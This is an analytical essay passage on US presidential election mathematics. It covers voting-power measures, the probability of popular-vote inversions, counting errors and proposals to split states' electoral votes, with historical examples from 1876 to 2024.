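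They took the margin in every state except DC in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000, ignoring which candidate won, and fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to n^α. α would be −0.5 under random voting and 0 if size and closeness were unrelated. The best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03 according to the 2002 paper, which used the same data. Large states have somewhat closer elections, but the effect is far weaker than the square-root rule requires.

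California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. Under random voting its margins should typically be about a sixth as wide as Vermont's, whereas the fitted curve makes them a little over half as wide. California then had 54 electoral votes and Vermont three. Multiplying through, the square-root rule makes a Californian's vote 2.9 times as powerful as a Vermonter's, and the fitted exponent makes it about 0.85 times as powerful. The large-state advantage is gone, and the two-vote bonus leaves Vermont slightly ahead. (This assumes that the typical size of a state's margins is a fair guide to how often it comes near a tie, which is reasonable if the margins of large and small states have distributions of similar shape.)

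The pattern also appears outside presidential elections. Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis for state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

Penrose's rule fails because voters don't decide independently. A recession or a popular candidate moves votes across a whole state, region or country at once, and adding more voters doesn't average out the swing. The 2004 paper tested this explanation by taking the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifting each year's results so that the nation split evenly, and grouping the districts at random into imaginary states. With the national, regional and state swings removed, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly Penrose's value. I find this the most persuasive part of the critique because real votes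 follow the square-root rule once only those swings, which the rule leaves out, are removed.

Estimates that use everything known before an election give similar results. Andrew Gelman, Gary King and John Boscardin used forecasting models to calculate the chance of a decisive vote in each state for the elections from 1952 to 1992, leaving out 1968. The average chance barely varied with a state's size, though it was slightly higher in the smallest states. For 2000, Gelman and colleagues added random national, regional, state and district swings to the actual results and simulated the election 500 times. Voters in New Mexico, where the race was close, had far more power than voters in Massachusetts, and state size again made little difference. Gelman and colleagues also report that a direct vote largely loses its advantage in average voting power in simulations based on real elections.

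### Judging a constitution without knowing the parties

Miller accepts that random voting looks nothing like real voting but argues that this doesn't matter, because Banzhaf's measure concerns a priori power, the power that follows from the rules alone. People who write a constitution can't foresee which states will be competitive in fifty years, and arguably should ignore that information even if they had it. They should choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know nothing about the voters and so have no reason to assume that votes differ from independent coin tosses.

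Banzhaf himself had drawn a similar distinction between inequalities built into the rules and those that arise from how people vote, such as the powerlessness of a Republican in a solidly Democratic state. New York's highest court took the same position in a 1967 case about weighted voting on county boards, holding that the power a legislator "possesses in theory" was what counted.

Gelman and colleagues accept that rules should be judged in advance. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for being far from the political center. But they argue that treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat voters, states and parties equally and still allow neighbors' votes to be correlated. In such models, the chance of a decisive vote can fall in proportion to 1/√n, 1/n, or anything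 in between, where n is the number of voters.

This answer seems right. Not knowing which party Ohio will prefer is a good reason to leave Ohio's preferences out of a constitution, but it doesn't justify assuming that Ohioans decide independently of each other, when voters in every electoral system the critics examined do not. Miller's reply defends Banzhaf's figures as a description of the rules under one particular assumption, but it doesn't make that assumption neutral. When Kikuchi and Koriyama later compared allocation rules, they assumed that preferences are symmetric between the candidates and independent across states, but they didn't require voters within a state to decide independently.

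### The chance of deciding an actual election

A voter deciding whether to vote in a particular election needs to know the chance that one vote will decide it, and Miller agrees that the states may rank quite differently on this measure than on a priori power. A Californian has about three times the a priori power of a New Hampshire voter, but the New Hampshire voter may well have the better chance of deciding a particular election.

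A state's competitiveness can affect the influence of one vote much more than its size does. If forecasts of a state's vote share have a standard error of three percentage points, a tie is about 260 times less likely in a state forecast to split 60 to 40 than in an equally large state forecast to split evenly. By comparison, the largest ratio of voting power that Banzhaf found between two places was 3.3.

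The two events in the calculation are also no longer independent. If a national election is close enough for Utah's electoral votes to matter, Utah will almost certainly have voted heavily Republican, so its voters are hardly ever doubly decisive. In a state near the national average, a close state result and a close national result tend to occur together.

Recounts barely change the probability that one vote is decisive. An election can be disputed without an exact tie, as Florida's was in 2000, and then no single ballot clearly decides it. But each extra vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning the dispute. Gelman and colleagues show that these small effects, added up over the whole range of disputable results, give the same probability as the simple calculation that ignores recounts.

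Banzhaf thought that campaigns partly confirmed his figures, because candidates spent heavily in large states and parties often nominated New Yorkers. Later campaigns suggest that much of this was due to those states being competitive. Strömberg finds that California and New York received 12 and 10 percent of candidate visits in 1976, more than any other state. Candidates completely neglected both in 2020, when they were still among the largest states but no longer close. In his model, visits instead depend on the probability that a state is both close and decisive, which was highest in Pennsylvania in 2024.

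## Since 1948: how often the popular-vote loser wins

Banzhaf and his critics disagreed about whether voters decide independently. The same question determines how often a model of a two-level election produces an inversion. For a large country with two evenly matched parties, the modeled frequency ranges from almost zero to about one election in five, depending on how votes are correlated within and between states. Election returns narrow this range considerably, at least for close elections.

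### Three states and upward

In 1948 the mathematician Kenneth May used the uniform margin model to study an odd number of equal states, each with one electoral vote and an odd number of voters.

The smallest case has three states of three voters. Each state is equally likely to give candidate A zero, one, two or three votes, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely results. A can win with fewer votes than B only by getting two votes in each of two states and none in the third. There are three such results for A and three for B, so the probability of an inversion is 6/64, or 9.4 percent.

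With many voters in each of the three states, an inversion requires one state to vote against the other two by a margin larger than theirs combined. The states split two to one with probability 3/4. Given such a split, the lone state's margin exceeds the sum of the other two with probability 1/6. The probability of an inversion is therefore 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, calculated exact values for three, four and five equal states under both the uniform margin model and the random voting model. For each larger number of states, they simulated a million elections. The last row of the table gives the theoretical limits.

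| Number of equal states | Random voting | Uniform margins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Very many | 20.6% | 16.7% |

The figures for four states are low because four states split two to two in three elections out of eight, and a tied electoral vote doesn't count as an inversion. For odd numbers of states, the simulated rates leveled off at around 20.5 percent under random voting and 16.5 percent under uniform margins.

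According to *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018), May proved that the rate under uniform margins approaches 1/6, and Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook proved the other limit, 20.595 percent, in 1975.

### Why the limits are 1/6 and 20.6 percent

One short argument gives both numbers. Take n equal states with independent margins t_1 to t_n, each as likely to favor A as B. A's popular lead is proportional to the sum of the margins, and A's electoral lead is the sum of their signs:

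popular lead: t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n

electoral lead: sign(t_1) + sign(t_2) + … + sign(t_n)

An inversion occurs when the two sums have opposite signs. Since the states are independent, the correlation between the sums is the same as the correlation r between one state's margin and its sign. A margin times its own sign is just its size, |t|, so

r = (average of |t|) / √(average of t²)

When n is large, the central limit theorem makes the two sums behave like a pair of normal variables with correlation r. Such a pair can be pictured as a point scattered evenly in all directions around an origin, with its position measured along two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(r). The two measurements have opposite signs when the point lies in either of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The wedges take up 2 × arccos(r) of the full circle of 2π, so

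P(inversion) = arccos(r) / π

If state margins t are uniformly distributed, the average of |t| is 1/2 and the average of t² is 1/3, so r = (1/2)/√(1/3) = √3/2. The probability that the popular-vote loser wins is then arccos(r)/π = 1/6. If voters choose at random, a state's margin is approximately normal, so r = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and the probability is 20.6 percent.

The formula also implies that inversions are common when some states are landslides and others are nearly tied, as in the earlier five-state example. If half the states had margins of 2 points and half had margins of 40, r would be 0.74 and the inversion rate would be 23 percent. If every state had a margin of the same size, r would be 1 and inversions would never happen.

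### Uneven elections and shared swings

The models' rate of one in five or six is far above the historical rate. Feix and colleagues explain that both models describe only elections with no national favorite. In one model, people vote at random, so the leading candidate in a country of 150 million voters would typically be ahead by about 12,000 votes. The other draws state margins from a uniform distribution, so states can lean heavily either way, but the leans mostly cancel out nationally.

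Giving A a national lead lowers the inversion rate. In one version with 51 equal states, A's vote share in each state is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-point range centered on A's average. The inversion rate is then about 7 percent when that average is 52 percent, and about 1.5 percent when it is 53 percent.

A different assumption nearly eliminates inversions. De Mouzon and colleagues supposed that all voters in all states share a single random lean toward one candidate, with every lean equally likely. The states then differ only by chance, so the popular and electoral votes disagree only if the shared lean is extremely close to even. For three states of n voters each, they numerically found an inversion rate of about 0.13/√n, or roughly one in 7,600 when each state has a million voters. Kazuya Kikuchi proved that the rate goes to zero as the number of voters grows, for any number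 of states and whatever their sizes and weights.

Real states fall between these models because they share national swings but also differ from one another in lasting ways. The theory shows which features of the electorate matter, but measuring their size requires election returns.

### The inversions so far

Four presidential elections since 1828 have had undisputed inversions, out of 50. All four put a Republican in office.

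| Year | Popular-vote leader | Votes | Electoral votes | President | Votes | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Samuel Tilden | 4,288,546 | 184 | Rutherford Hayes | 4,034,311 | 185 |
| 1888 | Grover Cleveland | 5,534,488 | 168 | Benjamin Harrison | 5,443,892 | 233 |
| 2000 | Al Gore | 50,999,897 | 266 | George W. Bush | 50,456,002 | 271 |
| 2016 | Hillary Clinton | 65.9 million | 227 | Donald Trump | 63.0 million | 304 |

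Tilden led by 3 percentage points, Cleveland by 0.8, Gore by 0.5 and Clinton by 2.1. Only Tilden had more than half of all the votes.

The two older cases are poor evidence about what the electorate wanted. In 1876 the parties disputed 20 electoral votes, 19 in Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina and one in Oregon, and a fifteen-member commission gave them all to Hayes by a vote of eight to seven. White Southerners had used violence and intimidation to keep Black citizens, most of them Republicans, from voting. The same suppression accounts for much of Cleveland's popular-vote lead of 90,596 in 1888, so there might well have been no inversion in either year if the elections had been free.

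The 1824 election was different because the House of Representatives decided it. Andrew Jackson led John Quincy Adams by 152,901 popular votes to 114,023 and by 99 electoral votes to 84, but with four candidates, nobody had an electoral majority. The House chose Adams, with 13 of the 24 state delegations. The national popular-vote totals are also incomplete, because six states had no popular vote that year.

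Whether the popular-vote loser won in 1960 depends on how one counts Alabama's votes, because the Democratic slate there included both electors pledged to John F. Kennedy and electors who opposed him. Some ways of dividing the slate's votes put Richard Nixon ahead in the national popular vote, which would make Kennedy's victory an inversion and the only one to favor a Democrat.

Inversions also happen outside the United States. In Britain in 1951, Labour won 48.7 percent of the vote and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0 percent and 321 seats. Feix and colleagues found another inversion around the French city of Caen in 2001. Left-wing parties won 54 percent of the vote in 18 towns that share a council, but only 26 of the council's 70 seats, because the right had won the city of Caen.

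### The tipping-point state

The tipping-point state is the one that brings the winner's total to 270 when electoral votes are added up state by state, from the winner's largest margin to the smallest. If a party's margin in that state is better than its national margin, the electoral map favors that party by roughly the difference between the two.

In 2016, Trump won 306 electoral votes before faithless electors. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* gives his margins as 0.22 points in Michigan, 0.72 in Pennsylvania and 0.76 in Wisconsin. His other states had 260 electoral votes, so Wisconsin's ten took him to exactly 270. He won Wisconsin, the tipping-point state, by 0.8 points while losing the national popular vote by 2.1 points, an advantage of 2.9 points.

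| Year | Republican margin nationally | Tipping-point state | Republican margin there | Republican advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −0.5 | Florida | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2012 | −3.9 | Colorado | −5.4 | −1.5 |
| 2016 | −2.1 | Wisconsin | +0.8 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | +1.5 | Pennsylvania | +1.7 | 0.2 |

If opinion had shifted equally in every state in 2012, Mitt Romney could have won the popular vote by a point and still lost to Barack Obama. By 2016 the Electoral College advantage had moved to the Republicans. It was nearly four points in 2020 and had almost disappeared by 2024.

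The advantage changes because it depends on where a party gains votes. Between 2020 and 2024 the national margin moved about six points toward Trump, but Pennsylvania's moved only about three. New York's moved about ten and California's about nine. Harris still won both states easily, so Trump's gains there raised his popular vote without adding any electoral votes. Such a change can happen within one four-year term and has little to do with the states' weights.

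The measure assumes that a national swing would move every state by the same amount. That assumption is reasonable for working out who benefited from a given map, but states also move independently, so the measure can't give the probability of an inversion.

### Simulating elections since 1836

Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, estimated that probability from state returns. They used three periods in which the same two parties competed: 1836 to 1852 for Whigs and Democrats, and 1872 to 1888 and 1988 to 2016 for Republicans and Democrats. They left out the Civil War years and most of the early twentieth century, whose landslides provide little information about close elections.

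In their basic model, a party's share of the two-party vote in a state is the state's average for the period plus two random shocks, a national swing that moves every state equally and a shock specific to that state. For the modern period, the estimated standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points for the national swing and 2.7 for the state shocks. The researchers drew 100,000 elections from the model, applied the Electoral College's rules to each, and counted the inversions.

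Eight modern elections are too few to establish how states move together, so the researchers repeated the exercise with many other models. Some added shocks shared by states in the same region or with similar racial makeup or education. Others used no estimated distribution and built each imaginary election from real results, combining, for example, one state's vote from 1992 with another's from 2008. In about 300 further versions, the researchers assumed a range of shock sizes instead of estimating them.

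In elections with a popular-vote margin under one point (about 1.3 million votes at 2016 turnout), the probability of an inversion was about 40 percent in all three periods. For margins under two points, it was over 30 percent. In the basic modern model, a Democrat who won the popular vote by three points lost the election 16 percent of the time. Leaving out the years with real inversions changed these estimates little. With 2000 excluded from the data, the estimated probability of an inversion was still above 50 percent for a popular vote as close as that year's.

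The models agree partly because of how the inversion rate is defined. At an exact popular-vote tie, one of the two candidates must still win the electoral vote, so the two parties' chances add up to one. In any smooth model, the inversion rate averaged over both parties is therefore about 50 percent very close to a tie. How slowly the rate falls as the margin grows depends on the data, and even a popular-vote lead of more than a million votes leaves the outcome very uncertain.

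The models' estimates of the share of modern elections with a margin under one point range from 7 to 23 percent, and the overall inversion rate depends heavily on that share. The 40 percent figure is therefore of little use for predicting 2028 without a forecast of how close the race will be. In the version published in 2022, Geruso and colleagues conclude that the country has had so few inversions only because it has had so few elections, and fewer close ones. Six of the 48 elections from 1828 to 2016 had a margin under one point, and two of those were inversions, or three if 1960 is counted.

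### Which party inversions favor, and why

In the basic modern model, a Republican who narrowly loses the popular vote wins the presidency about 65 percent of the time, and a Democrat in the same position about 35 percent. One reason is that Democrats throughout this period, like Clinton in 2016, tended to win large states by wide margins and lose other large states narrowly. Republicans win between 69 and 93 percent of all modern inversions, depending on the model. These shares are higher than 65 percent partly because Republicans were also more likely to narrowly lose the popular vote.

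The asymmetry has not always favored Republicans. In the models, it favored Democrats from 1872 to 1888, although Republicans won both inversions that occurred in those years. For the Whig period, its direction depends on the model. The record of four Republican inversions and no undisputed Democratic ones therefore overstates any lasting Republican advantage.

Geruso and colleagues also kept the simulated votes fixed and changed the counting rules to see what causes inversions. Removing each state's two Senate-based electoral votes hardly changed the inversion rate in the basic modern model (from 43 to 42 percent for margins under one point), but it brought the two parties closer to balance. Replacing winner-take-all with a proportional split into whole electoral votes lowered the overall rate much more, though not in the very closest elections.

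Some inversions remain even after removing both the Senate-based electoral votes and winner-take-all, partly because turnout differs between states. Votes cast as a share of census population recently ranged from 26 percent in Nevada to 53 percent in Maine. In 1852, they ranged from 5 percent in Alabama to 63 percent in California. Most Alabama residents could not vote, and enslaved people added to the state's electoral weight. Making both changes therefore aligns the electoral vote with the popular vote less closely for nineteenth-century elections than for current ones.

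### Miscounted ballots

A two-level election is also more sensitive to random counting errors, at least when the voters are evenly divided. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which each voter chooses by tossing a fair coin, and a machine then misrecords each ballot independently with a small probability ε. Mossel asks how often these errors change the winner.

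For a single national count, the true and recorded totals have a correlation of 1 − 2ε. The wedge argument gives the probability that they favor different candidates:

q = arccos(1 − 2ε) / π

If one ballot in 10,000 is wrong, q is 0.64 percent. In a two-level election the same formula applies inside each state, so each state's result changes with probability q. The state results are themselves like coin tosses, some of them recorded wrongly, and with very many equal states the formula applies a second time:

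P(national result changes) = arccos(1 − 2q) / π

Putting in q = 0.0064 gives 5.1 percent, eight times the rate for a single count.

Fifty-one states are too few for this limit to be accurate when errors are rare. At one error in 10,000, all 51 states keep their original winners 72 percent of the time. Counting the possibilities directly for 51 equal states gives 3.1 percent, about five times the rate for a single count.

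| Ballots recorded wrongly | Single national count | 51 equal states | Very many equal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.4% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Heilman (2020) says in *Designing Stable Elections* that random errors are more than four times as likely to change the result under the Electoral College as under a majority vote. The table shows that any such ratio depends on the error rate and grows as errors become rarer.

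No fair rule does better than a simple majority against errors of this kind. Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved in 2005 that majority voting is the most stable of all rules in which each voter has only a small influence. A dictatorship is more stable, because only one ballot can go wrong. Heilman also proves that, among rules that give both candidates an equal chance, majority rule leaves the fewest situations in which an adversary can alter the outcome by changing a fixed number of ballots after the vote. In 2000, for example, switching 269 of Bush's votes in Florida to Gore would have made Gore president, whereas erasing Gore's national lead would have taken about 272,000 switches.

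The figures for random errors are much less relevant to real elections, because they come from coin-toss voting, which leaves the country and every state almost exactly tied. Even Florida in 2000 was not close enough for rare random errors to matter. Bush led by 537 votes out of the 5.8 million cast for the two main candidates, and an error rate of one vote in 10,000 would typically have moved that lead by about 50. At one error in 100 votes, the result would have been reversed about 14 percent of the time.

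*Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* gives an example in which voters influence one another, so their votes are positively correlated and leads are large. Even miscounting a random 40 percent of the ballots would then almost never change the winner.

Errors that push in one direction are more dangerous because they don't cancel out. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* presents evidence that candidates gained from being listed first in that state, including in the 2016 presidential race. Trump's name came first on every ballot in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida, three of the states he won most narrowly, although Clinton's came first in Pennsylvania. A small effect of this kind could decide a close state, and the independent-error model leaves it out.

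### Campaigns under a popular vote

One objection to calling the popular-vote leader the rightful winner of an inversion is that the candidates were not trying to win the popular vote. If the national popular vote had decided the election, both parties would have campaigned in different places, perhaps with different policies, and turnout would have changed too.

The objection is much stronger for 2000 than for 2016. Suppose a popular-vote campaign had brought out five million more voters for the two main candidates and changed nobody else's vote. Bush would have needed about 55 percent of the new voters to overtake Gore in 2000, which is quite possible. Trump would have needed about 79 percent to overtake Clinton in 2016. He could also have won over existing voters, so this doesn't prove Clinton would have won.

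The same uncertainty applies to the claim that the Electoral College winner would also have won a national vote. It doesn't affect Geruso and colleagues' estimates of how often the existing rules elect the candidate who gets fewer votes under those rules.

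## Since 1950: plans to divide each state's electoral votes

If winner-take-all causes most of the gap between votes and electoral votes, an obvious remedy is for each state to divide its electoral votes, either in proportion to its popular vote or by district. When applied to real elections, these plans sometimes change the winner, and the new winner isn't always the candidate with more popular votes nationwide.

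### The Lodge-Gossett amendment

Proposals to change the Electoral College had come up in nearly every Congress since 1797, according to Silva's *The Lodge-Gossett Resolution*. On February 1, 1950, the Senate approved one of these proposals by 64 to 27. Its sponsors were Senator Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., a Massachusetts Republican, and Representative Ed Gossett, a Texas Democrat.

The amendment would have abolished the electors but kept each state's number of electoral votes. Each candidate would have received that number multiplied by their share of the state's popular vote, cut off at three decimal places. A candidate with 46 percent of the vote in New York, which then had 47 electoral votes, would have received 21.620. This fractional form of the proportional rule requires a constitutional amendment because a state cannot appoint a fraction of an elector.

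As introduced, the amendment gave the presidency to the candidate with the most electoral votes. According to FairVote's *Past Attempts at Reform*, senators added a requirement that the winner receive at least 40 percent of the electoral votes. If no candidate did, a joint session of Congress would choose the president.

The sponsors had different aims. Lodge favored a national popular vote and hoped to help Republicans in the South. Gossett wanted to reduce the influence of Black, Jewish, Italian and union voters in the big northern states, where both parties competed for them. He told a House committee in 1949 that he resented how much more a Black vote in Harlem counted than a white vote in Texas.

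The amendment would have served Gossett's purpose well. Under the proportional rule, a state adds its electoral votes times its margin to a candidate's lead, so close states add almost nothing. In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt narrowly carried New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Michigan, which gave him a lead of 129 electoral votes under winner-take-all. The amendment would have reduced that lead to about five. The eleven former Confederate states, which had 127 electoral votes and voted 76 percent Democratic, would have given him a lead of 67. Jim Crow laws prevented nearly all Black southerners from voting, yet the southern states would have kept all their electoral votes.

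The historian Alexander Keyssar, quoted in Every Vote Equal's *Analysis of Seven Proposals for Presidential Election Reform*, says liberals in the Senate had been "asleep at the switch". Liberal members and Black advisers from outside Congress then recognized Gossett's aim, and within weeks the House rejected the amendment by about two to one.

### District laws and party advantage

In 1969 Senator Karl Mundt of South Dakota and 17 other senators sponsored a district amendment, whose text appears in National Popular Vote's *Congressional-District Method of Awarding Electoral Votes* (2024). Under it, state legislatures would have drawn compact electoral districts of nearly equal population and kept them until the next census. Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada proposed a new version of the fractional rule the same year. The House instead approved an amendment for a direct popular vote, which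 a Senate filibuster stopped in 1970.

Maine adopted the district rule by state law in 1969, and Nebraska followed in 1991. Maine has used the rule in fourteen presidential elections and split its electoral votes in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Nebraska has used it in nine and split its votes in 2008, 2020 and 2024. In Florida, a district bill passed the state House in 1992 but failed in the state Senate.

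Several later proposals would have helped the party that expected to lose the state. In 2007 a group that shared an address with a law firm for the California Republican Party proposed a ballot initiative, the Presidential Election Reform Act, to apply the district rule to California's 55 electoral votes. Under that rule, George W. Bush would have won 22 of them in 2004 instead of none. Critics argued that under Article II only the legislature, not the voters, could change how the state allocated its electoral votes. The courts never had to decide, because the backers lacked the money and time to qualify for the June 2008 ballot and filed no signatures for the November ballot.

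After 2010, Republicans controlled the governments of six states that Obama carried in both 2008 and 2012: Florida, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Wisconsin. Dominic Pileggi, the Republican leader of Pennsylvania's Senate, proposed the district rule for his state in 2011. In 2012 he proposed dividing 18 of its 20 electoral votes proportionally and giving the other two to the statewide winner. If all six states had used this proportional plan in 2012, Obama's lead there would have fallen from 106–0 to 61–45, and his national total from 332 to 287. A Pennsylvania Democrat, Clifford Levine, pointed out that nobody was proposing to divide the votes of Texas or Georgia. None of the six states changed its rule.

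In Nebraska, the same party calculation favors a return to winner-take-all. The state votes Republican, but Democrats have won the Omaha district three times. If Harris had also carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2024, she would have had exactly 270 electoral votes with Omaha's and 269 without it, one short of a majority.

Republicans tried twice that year to change the law before the election. Hammel's *What if all states adopted Nebraska's 'blue dot' approach for president?* reports that Senator Mike McDonnell, who had left the Democratic Party, refused to support the change because the district rule brought campaign attention and money to Omaha. In January 2025 Senator Loren Lippincott introduced another winner-take-all bill, Legislative Bill 3. Republicans then held 33 seats, exactly the number needed to end a filibuster, but at least two of them wanted the state's voters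 to decide. The bill did not become law.

Nebraska still had the district rule after the November 2026 elections. Republicans came out of those elections with 30 legislative seats, according to *With no supermajority, Nebraska lawmakers eager to find compromise on big challenges* (Dunker, 2026). A new bill would therefore need at least three votes from outside the party to overcome a filibuster.

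### Rounding to whole electors

A state can also adopt the proportional rule on its own if it rounds to whole electors. (Colorado's voters rejected such a plan in 2004.) National Popular Vote's *Whole-Number Proportional Method of Awarding Electoral Votes* describes the usual procedure:

1. Divide each candidate's votes by all votes cast in the state.
2. Multiply each share by the state's number of electoral votes.
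3. Give each candidate the whole number in the result.
4. Give any electoral votes left over to the candidates with the largest fractions.

Hawaii had four electoral votes in 2000. Gore won 55.8 percent of the vote, Bush 37.5 percent and Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, 5.9 percent. Multiplying these shares by four gives 2.232, 1.499 and 0.235. Gore would get two electoral votes and Bush one based on the whole numbers. The remaining vote would go to Bush, who has the largest fractional remainder. The state would split two to two even though Gore led by 18 points.

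With only two candidates, a state with four electoral votes splits evenly when the leader has less than 62.5 percent. The leader gets three votes between 62.5 and 87.5 percent, and all four above that. In a state with three electoral votes, any lead up to 83 to 17 produces a two-to-one split. In 2000, Gore would still have received all three of Washington, DC's electoral votes, because his 85 percent came to 2.555 votes and his fractional remainder was the largest.

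Candidates would therefore have little reason to visit a state unless their support there was near a rounding threshold. National Popular Vote estimates that only about 29 electoral votes, in about 26 states, would typically be competitive. The fractional rule has no thresholds, so additional votes would help a candidate everywhere.

### Five elections under different rules

The table applies these rules to the votes actually cast. The gap is the popular-vote leader's share of the electoral vote minus that candidate's share of the popular vote, in percentage points.

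| Election and popular-vote leader | Rule | Leader's electoral votes | Main opponent's | Leader's electoral share | Gap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Kennedy (49.7%) | Actual | 303 | 219 | 56.4% | +6.7 | Kennedy |
| | District | 250 | 279 | 46.8% | −2.9 | Nixon |
| 2000, Gore (48.4%) | Actual | 266 | 271 | 49.4% | +1.1 | Bush |
| | Fractional | 258.3 | 259.2 | 48.0% | −0.4 | Bush, if no majority is needed |
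| | Whole-number | 262 | 263 | 48.7% | +0.3 | House chooses |
| | District | 250 | 288 | 46.5% | −1.9 | Bush |
| 2012, Obama (51.1%) | Actual | 332 | 206 | 61.7% | +10.6 | Obama |
| | District | 265 | 273 | 49.3% | −1.8 | Romney |
| 2016, Clinton (48.2%) | Actual | 227 | 304 | 42.2% | −6.0 | Trump |
| | Fractional, two parties only | 272.4 | 265.6 | 50.6% | −0.5 | Clinton |
| | Whole-number | 261 | 261 | 48.5% | +0.3 | House chooses |
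| | District | 248 | 290 | 46.1% | −2.1 | Trump |
| 2024, Trump (49.8%) | Actual | 312 | 226 | 58.0% | +8.2 | Trump |
| | District | 292 | 246 | 54.3% | +4.5 | Trump |

The district results for 1960 and 2000 come from *Electoral College Warfare* (Bensen 2001). Clark Bensen, a data consultant who had compiled district returns for the Republican National Committee, warns that the older data have gaps. His 1960 total is three electoral votes short, too few to change the winner. For 2012, Hammel gives Romney 273 electoral votes and Obama 262. The missing three are presumably Washington, DC's, so the table adds them to Obama's total. For 2016 and 2024, the table combines the states each candidate carried with the district counts in The Downballot's *It's here*, which has Trump winning 230 districts to 205 both times.

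Every Vote Equal reports the fractional result for 2000, and Miller reports the one for 2016. Miller's gap is relative to Clinton's 51.1 percent of the two-party vote. National Popular Vote reports the 2016 whole-number tie. The 2000 whole-number result comes from applying the four steps above to every state's returns, which also gives Nader 13 electoral votes.

The district rule brings electoral-vote shares closer to popular-vote shares, with an average absolute gap of 2.6 points compared with 6.5 in the actual results. Yet it produces four inversions in these five elections, compared with two under the actual rules. One of the four, in 1960, depends on crediting Kennedy with the popular-vote lead, which the Alabama count leaves in doubt. In 2012, winner-take-all exaggerated Obama's win by more than ten points but still elected the popular-vote winner. The district rule would have elected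 Romney, even though its gap was less than two points. The average gap is therefore a poor test of a rule for filling a single office.

These five elections are not a random sample, and candidates would have campaigned differently under other rules. But Bensen found the same pattern after recalculating all thirteen elections from 1952 to 2000. The district rule would have reduced the gap in twelve of them, for example from 40 points to 23 in 1980. It would also have made Nixon president in 1960 and produced a 269–269 tie in 1976, when Jimmy Carter won the popular vote by two points.

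The fractional rule has gaps of half a point or less but would still have elected Bush in 2000, if a plurality of electoral votes were enough to win. Gore led by 543,816 popular votes but would have trailed by 0.9 electoral votes. With the minor candidates' votes left out, Bush would still have won by 269.231 to 268.769. The cause is differences in the states' electoral weights and turnout. Wyoming had one electoral vote for every 73,000 ballots and Florida one for every 239,000, so a ballot in Wyoming counted more than three times as much. Supporters of a fractional rule limited to the top two candidates have said it makes inversions extremely unlikely. Their claim is reasonable for popular-vote leads of a few points, but not for one as narrow as Gore's.

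In both whole-number cases in the table, no candidate reaches 270 and the House chooses the president. According to National Popular Vote, the same would have happened in 1992 and 1996. Judging by which party controlled each state's delegation, the group expects the House would have rejected the popular-vote leader in 1996, when Bill Clinton won the popular vote by 8.5 points, and in 2000 and 2016. State laws cannot remove this risk, because the majority requirement and the House vote are in the Constitution.

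### Inversions and district lines

The district rule can produce inversions because lopsided districts waste votes just as lopsided states do. In 2024 Trump won the median congressional district, Arizona's 1st, by about three points, twice his national margin. A Democrat could therefore have narrowly won the popular vote and still lost most districts.

District boundaries also affect the result, and in most states politicians draw them. Obama carried Florida, Ohio and Virginia in 2012, but Romney won a majority of the congressional districts in each. When Pileggi proposed the district rule for Pennsylvania, his party was about to draw the state's new map. President Benjamin Harrison, who owed his own election to winner-take-all, had warned of "the baneful influence of the gerrymander" when he objected to Michigan's district law in 1891.

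States can also redraw districts between censuses. Several did so before the 2026 midterms, and The Downballot has recalculated the 2024 presidential vote for the new districts. Under a national district rule, such changes could alter the electoral vote even if no voter switched sides. Mundt's amendment would have prevented mid-decade changes, but legislatures would still have drawn the districts. Winner-take-all by state has the advantage that state borders are fixed.

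Supporters of the district rule expect it to spread campaigning across the country. Randy Adkins, a political scientist in Omaha, told Hammel that Republicans would campaign in California and Democrats in Texas. That might happen, but the campaigns would be competing for fewer people. In 2020 the margin was under eight points in 72 of the 435 districts, or 17 percent, while 31 percent of Americans lived in states with margins that small.

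### Clear majorities, recounts and small parties

Defenders of winner-take-all argue that it gives the winner a clear majority. It produced an electoral majority in all five elections, and it turned Kennedy's popular lead of 0.2 points into a lead of 84 electoral votes. The argument is strong against the whole-number rule, which would have sent two of the five elections to the House. It is much weaker against the district rule, under which a candidate would also have won a majority in all five, though not in 1976. The fractional rule needs no majority if an amendment lowers the threshold, as Lodge-Gossett would have. A clear majority is also of doubtful value when it goes to the wrong candidate, as Trump's 304 electoral votes did in 2016 by the popular-vote standard.

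Winner-take-all is also said to confine recounts to a few states, and the 2000 dispute did center on Florida. But Florida's recount mattered so much only because winner-take-all gave Bush all 25 of the state's electoral votes for a 537-vote lead. Under the fractional rule, erasing his national lead would have taken about 107,000 switched votes in Florida instead of 269. Both sides would have had reason to look for errors in every state, but a recount would have been far less likely to change the result.

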